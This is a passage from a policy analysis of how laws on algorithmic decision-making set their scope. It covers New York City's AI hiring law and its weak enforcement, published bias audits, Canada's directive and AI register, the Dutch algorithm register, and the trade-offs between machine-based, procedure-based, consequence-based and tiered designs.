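The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) sets two conditions for covering a tool. A computer must have at least partly chosen the tool's inputs and how much each one counts. The employer must also rely on the output alone, give it more weight than any other criterion, or use it to overrule a conclusion based on other factors.

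New York City had used a wider definition before Local Law 144. A 2017 law on the city's own agencies covered "computerized implementations of algorithms" that help make decisions, according to *Transparency, Fairness, Data Protection, Neutrality* (2019). That would include a spreadsheet, but the law only set up a task force to survey what agencies were using. Under Local Law 144, an employer's three-factor filter for rejecting applicants is exempt if managers chose the factors. A language model that scores applicants using a written manual is harder to classify, because the manual fixes the items and points but a computer set the model's parameters.

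The weight condition is easy to avoid. Suppose an employer counts a tool's score as 30% of a candidate's total, and the interview and work experience as 35% each. The tool has the lowest weight, so the law doesn't apply. But if the tool's scores run from 0 to 100 while interviewers give nearly everyone between 70 and 80, the tool's score can change a total by up to 30 points, and the interview usually by no more than 3.5. If the scores for experience are just as close, the tool's score determines the outcome in most cases.

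In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for up to half an hour each, as a keen applicant might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers with jobs open in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer with no audit might not use such a tool, or might have decided its tool doesn't meet the definition, and nobody outside the company can check. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". They wrote to the employers, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it used such tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Its New York applicants may now face recruiters whose judgment nobody audits, which could be better or worse for them.

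New York's State Comptroller audited how New York City enforced its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called the enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city department responsible had reviewed the bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same set. Enforcement relied on complaints, but three-quarters of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. Hoodline (2026) reports that the department received only two complaints in that period. Applicants who never see a notice have little reason to complain, so the low number doesn't show that employers were obeying the law. The department has agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations.

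### What the published audits contain

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The 116 audits came from 44 reports and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central collection. Some employers had replaced an old audit with a new one at the same web address, so the earlier results disappeared.

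The audits compare selection rates by sex and race, as the four-fifths rule does. In 53% of them, at least one group's rate was below 80% of the comparison group's. Wright and colleagues had found only nine of 386 ratios below that level, but the 53% is a share of audits, and a single audit can contain dozens of ratios.

Missing data make many of the ratios unreliable. In 83% of the audits, the employer didn't know the race or sex of some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how far this could change a group's selection rate by supposing that all the unknown applicants belonged to that group:

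lowest possible rate = selected ÷ (applicants + unknown)

highest possible rate = (selected + unknown) ÷ (applicants + unknown)

Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men, so the ratio of their selection rates is 0.90. If another 20 applicants didn't state their sex, and all of them were women who weren't selected, the women's rate would be 45 ÷ 120, or 37.5%, and the ratio would be 0.75. On this assumption, 70% of the published ratios could really be below 0.8. The figure falls to 28% if the unknown applicants instead belong to each group in the same proportions as the known ones.

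Some audits used no data from real applicants. The rule allows "test data" when an employer has too few records. In some cases the auditors generated scores with a random number function, so the results couldn't show anything about the tool.

Under Local Law 144, an employer whose audit is sound but has alarming results can publish them and keep using the tool. In one of the department's worked examples, an employer scores 168 applicants for "culture fit", and 75% of the Hispanic men score above the median, compared with 25% of the Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. Other discrimination laws still apply. JD Supra's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use* describes a state law under which an employer may have to show that a practice with unequal effects is a business necessity.

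This gives employers a reason to hide bad results, because anyone who wants to sue could use a published ratio of 0.33 as evidence. Auditors told researchers that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. The maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, which may be less than the cost of losing a discrimination case.

### Canada's directive

Canada's federal rules cover much simpler methods. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* says they apply to any automated system that makes or supports an administrative decision, from fixed rules to generative AI, even if an officer makes the final decision. This includes systems that use criteria officials developed from experience, and systems that help decide whether to investigate someone. A Canadian version of the three-factor fraud profile would therefore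 be covered, at least while software ran it.

The guide leaves out plain calculations and clear legal criteria, such as a minimum age of 18. This sensibly spares departments from justifying every limit in a statute. But the department decides whether its own system is only a calculation. Robodebt's officials could easily have described income averaging that way, although it replaced inquiries that officers used to make.

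The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete an impact assessment and publish the results before using a system. In 2024, the Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had 51 questions about risks and 34 about ways to reduce them. The answers place the system on one of four levels, with stricter duties at higher levels. Departments must also notify people before a decision and update the assessment when the system changes.

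The public register had only 18 assessments in April 2024, according to CTV News' *Federal government used AI in hundreds of initiatives, new research database shows*. At the same time, The Logic reported that researchers had found 303 uses of AI in federal bodies. The ratio of 6% isn't a compliance rate, because the directive doesn't cover uses that play no part in decisions about people, systems from before April 2020 that haven't changed much, or exempt bodies such as the tax agency. However, Scassa notes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that only some of the required assessments are on the public portal.

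Nearly half of the published assessments concern the immigration department, according to World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground*. The department may automate more decisions than others do, or it may be better at filing its assessments. As in New York, the published documents can't show which, because nobody has a full list of the systems that should have an assessment.

The government published a wider AI register in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) found 409 systems in it, from 42 of more than 200 federal organisations. The OECD describes this first version as an early product assembled from existing documents, so an agency's absence from the register doesn't prove that the agency has no AI.

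Das and colleagues classify 86% of the systems as internal, but officials use some of them to make decisions about the public. One helps border staff with security screening, and another highlights details in applications to hire foreign workers. The entries rarely cover staff training or what staff should do when a system is wrong. Someone refused a work permit could learn from the register that software had highlighted parts of her employer's file, but would find little there to help her challenge the refusal.

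The assessments have a related weakness, because Canada's bias tests cover only the software's output even though a person must make the final decision in high-impact cases. The legal scholar Talia Gillis argues in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022) that regulators should test the combined decisions of person and machine. Kentucky's bail records support her argument, since judges there responded differently to the same score depending on the defendant's race.

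### The Dutch register and audits

The Netherlands opened a public register of government algorithms in December 2022. Its guidance asks agencies to list AI as well as simple rule-based methods that significantly affect people. The Netherlands Court of Audit had by then tested nine government algorithms, some of them simple, against a single set of requirements for areas such as data quality, privacy and security. Only three met all the requirements. One audit framework can evidently cover both simple rules and complex models, but all nine algorithms ran on computers, so the audit did not test the framework on procedures that people carry out by hand.

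Registration has gone less well. In 2024 the court counted 433 AI systems in 70 government bodies and found about 5% of them in the register. Agencies had no statutory duty to use it.

### Four ways to set the scope

Lawmakers who want better results could keep a machine-based scope and enforce it properly, or choose a different one. The table compares four designs, using the examples of a benefits agency that picks claimants for home visits with the three-factor profile and a city that has a language model apply its housing manual. In the tiered design, anyone who uses a formal procedure for important decisions has four basic duties: to publish it, validate it, give reasons for decisions and allow appeals. They have further duties if the procedure is automated, used at large scale or opaque.

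| Scope | Three-factor fraud profile | Language model applying the housing manual |
|---|---|---|
| Machine-based, with an inference test like the EU's | No duties | Testing, logs, technical documentation, human oversight and monitoring after launch |
| Procedure-based | Publication of the factors, validation and a check for adverse impact | Publication and validation of the manual, and a check that the model follows it |
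| Consequence-based | Reasons and appeal if the agency stops a benefit, but possibly nothing for the visit itself | Reasons and appeal for each refusal, and figures on refusals by group |
| Tiered | The four basic duties, plus a trial run and yearly figures by group because software screens so many claims | The four basic duties, plus version records, logs and regular retesting because the model is opaque and can change |

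Any design that requires publication needs an adjustment for the fraud profile, because some claimants who know the three factors will give a different address or hide that they live alone. The agency could show the factors to an outside auditor and publish them only after replacing them. Secrecy should have a time limit, though, because the Dutch student-grant profile ran for about a decade before journalists exposed its effects.

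Validating the profile means comparing it with random selection. The agency could visit 1,000 claimants selected by the profile and another 1,000 picked at random. If it finds 60 false claims among the first 1,000 and 50 among the second, the difference could easily be luck. The agency would then struggle to justify a profile that sends inspectors to some groups much more often than others. A law that covered only decisions to stop a benefit would miss this problem, because most of the people inspectors visit have done nothing wrong and never receive such a decision. Canada avoids this gap by including decisions to investigate.

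The language model needs two separate checks. The first tests whether the housing manual's points identify the families in greatest need. The second compares the model's scores with correct ones to test whether it applies the manual correctly. A machine-based law may require a lot of the second check and very little of the first. A procedure-based law could require too little of the second if its drafters assume that any person or machine will follow the rule.

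Krafft, Zweig and König make the general case for tiers in *How to regulate algorithmic decision-making*. The same technique can recommend a film or decide who gets medical treatment, so a single set of duties will be too strict for some uses and too weak for others. They write about systems that learn from data, but their reasoning applies equally to points tables.

Tiers work best when an outsider can verify the thresholds. A threshold of 10,000 cases a year is easy to check, and it would have covered Robodebt's manual phase, when officers handled 100,000. The test for opacity could be whether someone can work out the result by hand from the published rule and the facts. Automation is harder to define, but the extra duties could apply whenever a result takes effect without a person having established the facts. That would include cases where an officer spends ten seconds approving each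 result.

### When software can run any manual

Putting a manual into software used to require a programming project, so small offices with complicated rules often stayed on paper. A clerk can now give the manual and a case file to a language model and get a score in minutes. An office may score cases by hand on Monday and use the model on Tuesday, when it is busy, and the paperwork may look identical. Under a law that applies only when a machine is used, Tuesday's applicants would have rights that Monday's didn't, but enforcing those rights would require knowing which day the clerk used the model.

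Regulators also have a harder time enforcing testing before adoption, because there may be no purchase or launch to alert them. If the city has already validated its manual and keeps a set of correctly scored files, it can test a model on those files before any clerk uses it. Without them, it would have to build a test from scratch each time someone found a new tool.

The same models could make oversight of paper procedures cheaper. Suppose an auditor has a model rescore 10,000 files that clerks scored by hand, and the model disagrees with the clerks on 600. People can review those 600, plus a random 200 of the others in case the clerks and the model made the same mistakes. That is 800 files instead of 10,000. The model's errors would add some work, but here they wouldn't cause any family to lose an apartment.

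### Cost and overbreadth

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that meeting the requirements for an average high-risk system would cost €6,000 to €7,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. The minimum total of €9,000 is less than one cent per claim for an agency with a million claims, but €225 per applicant for a housing association with 40 applicants. A points table should cost less to check than an AI system because it has no training data or logs, but even a tenth of the €9,000 would be a lot for 40 applicants.

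The association could instead have two people score the same 20 files separately and compare their results. This smaller check would take about a day and show whether they read "eviction" the same way. A national body could validate a table that many associations share. Local Law 144 similarly lets employers pool their data for an audit, but Gerchick and colleagues often couldn't tell how much of a report concerned the employer that had posted it. Employers can share evidence that a test predicts performance, but each one should count its own rejections by group.

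Nobody has made a similar estimate for a law that covers paper procedures, because nobody has counted them. Canada needed years to list 409 AI systems, and its ministries presumably have far more tables, formulas and scoring guides. Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) reports that New York City still relies on its agencies to report their own AI tools. It would therefore be safer to introduce a wider law one field at a time, perhaps starting with housing and benefits, where agencies already keep case files and hear appeals.

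### Ways around each design

Organisations can look for ways around a law however its scope is set. Under a machine-based law, they can move a rule to paper, add a signature or, as in New York, give the tool slightly less weight than the interview. Under a consequence-based law, changing the method doesn't help, but they can relabel the decision. An employer might describe a rejection as "not progressing to the next stage", and an agency might call a frozen payment a "pending review". Lawmakers can deal with this by covering any step that ends or delays someone's application.

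Thresholds in a tiered law give people a reason to stay just below them. If a threshold is 10,000 cases, an agency that handles 24,000 could give three regional offices slightly different tables and report each table as a separate procedure with 8,000 cases. The law should count the cases under all versions of a procedure together.

An organisation could escape a procedure-based law, or the basic duties of a tiered one, by abandoning written rules. The city could go back to officials' unwritten judgment, or throw away the manual and ask the language model which family should get the apartment. Using the model this way would be worse, because there would be no rule to inspect and every applicant would depend on the same model.

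Little evidence shows how often this would happen. The use of hiring tests declined for a time after *Griggs*, but the federal parole authorities kept their written score after a court required public comment on it. Rewards may also help. US lenders, for example, have more freedom to consider age if they validate their scoring systems.

Extending lighter oversight to unwritten decisions would remove most of the remaining incentive to leave procedures unwritten. Every organisation that makes important decisions could file a short public statement naming its method, even if the entry is "officials decide case by case", record its reasons, and publish its results by group. In New York, such statements would have made public 23 private claims that the law didn't apply, so an inspector could have checked them. Organisations could still lie, but it is easier to punish them for a false statement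 than for saying nothing.

### The case for keeping AI-specific rules

New York's poor results are weak evidence against limiting a law to machine-run procedures. Employers decided for themselves whether the law applied, no one collected the audits in one place, and the department waited for complaints. A law covering all hiring methods would have failed in much the same way under those arrangements.

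Trained models also need rules that would make no sense for a points table. Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, notes that the European Commission justified its proposal by the opacity, complexity, unpredictability, autonomy and data dependence of machine learning. Requirements on training data, automatic logs and monitoring after launch address these features. Ebers objects to imposing them on predictable software because that would penalise the systems that are easiest to control. Although a technology industry association supported his research, and the Commission has since excluded ordinary spreadsheets and simple filters from the definition of AI, his argument is still a good reason to reserve the heavier requirements for systems that need them.

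AI rules can also cover the companies that build the tools. Local Law 144 regulates employers, but most employers lease their tools from vendors, who hold the training data and control the software. An employer that discovers a biased score can stop using the tool but usually can't fix it. A vendor required to fix the score could do so for every customer at once. Most paper tables have no vendor. The VI-SPDAT housing survey did have a publisher, but the publisher couldn't withdraw it from use.

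There is also a political argument for AI-specific rules. Lawmakers in many places are willing to regulate AI, while US agencies are dismantling general rules on hiring and credit. Canada's privacy bill of June 2026 leaves out AI as such but includes duties for automated decision systems, according to Chambers' *Doing Business In* (2026). Supporters of wider oversight who rejected every AI-specific law as too narrow could end up with nothing. They could instead accept the machine-based scope for logs, retesting and vendor duties, and ask only that the right to reasons and an appeal apply whether or not a computer calculated the score.
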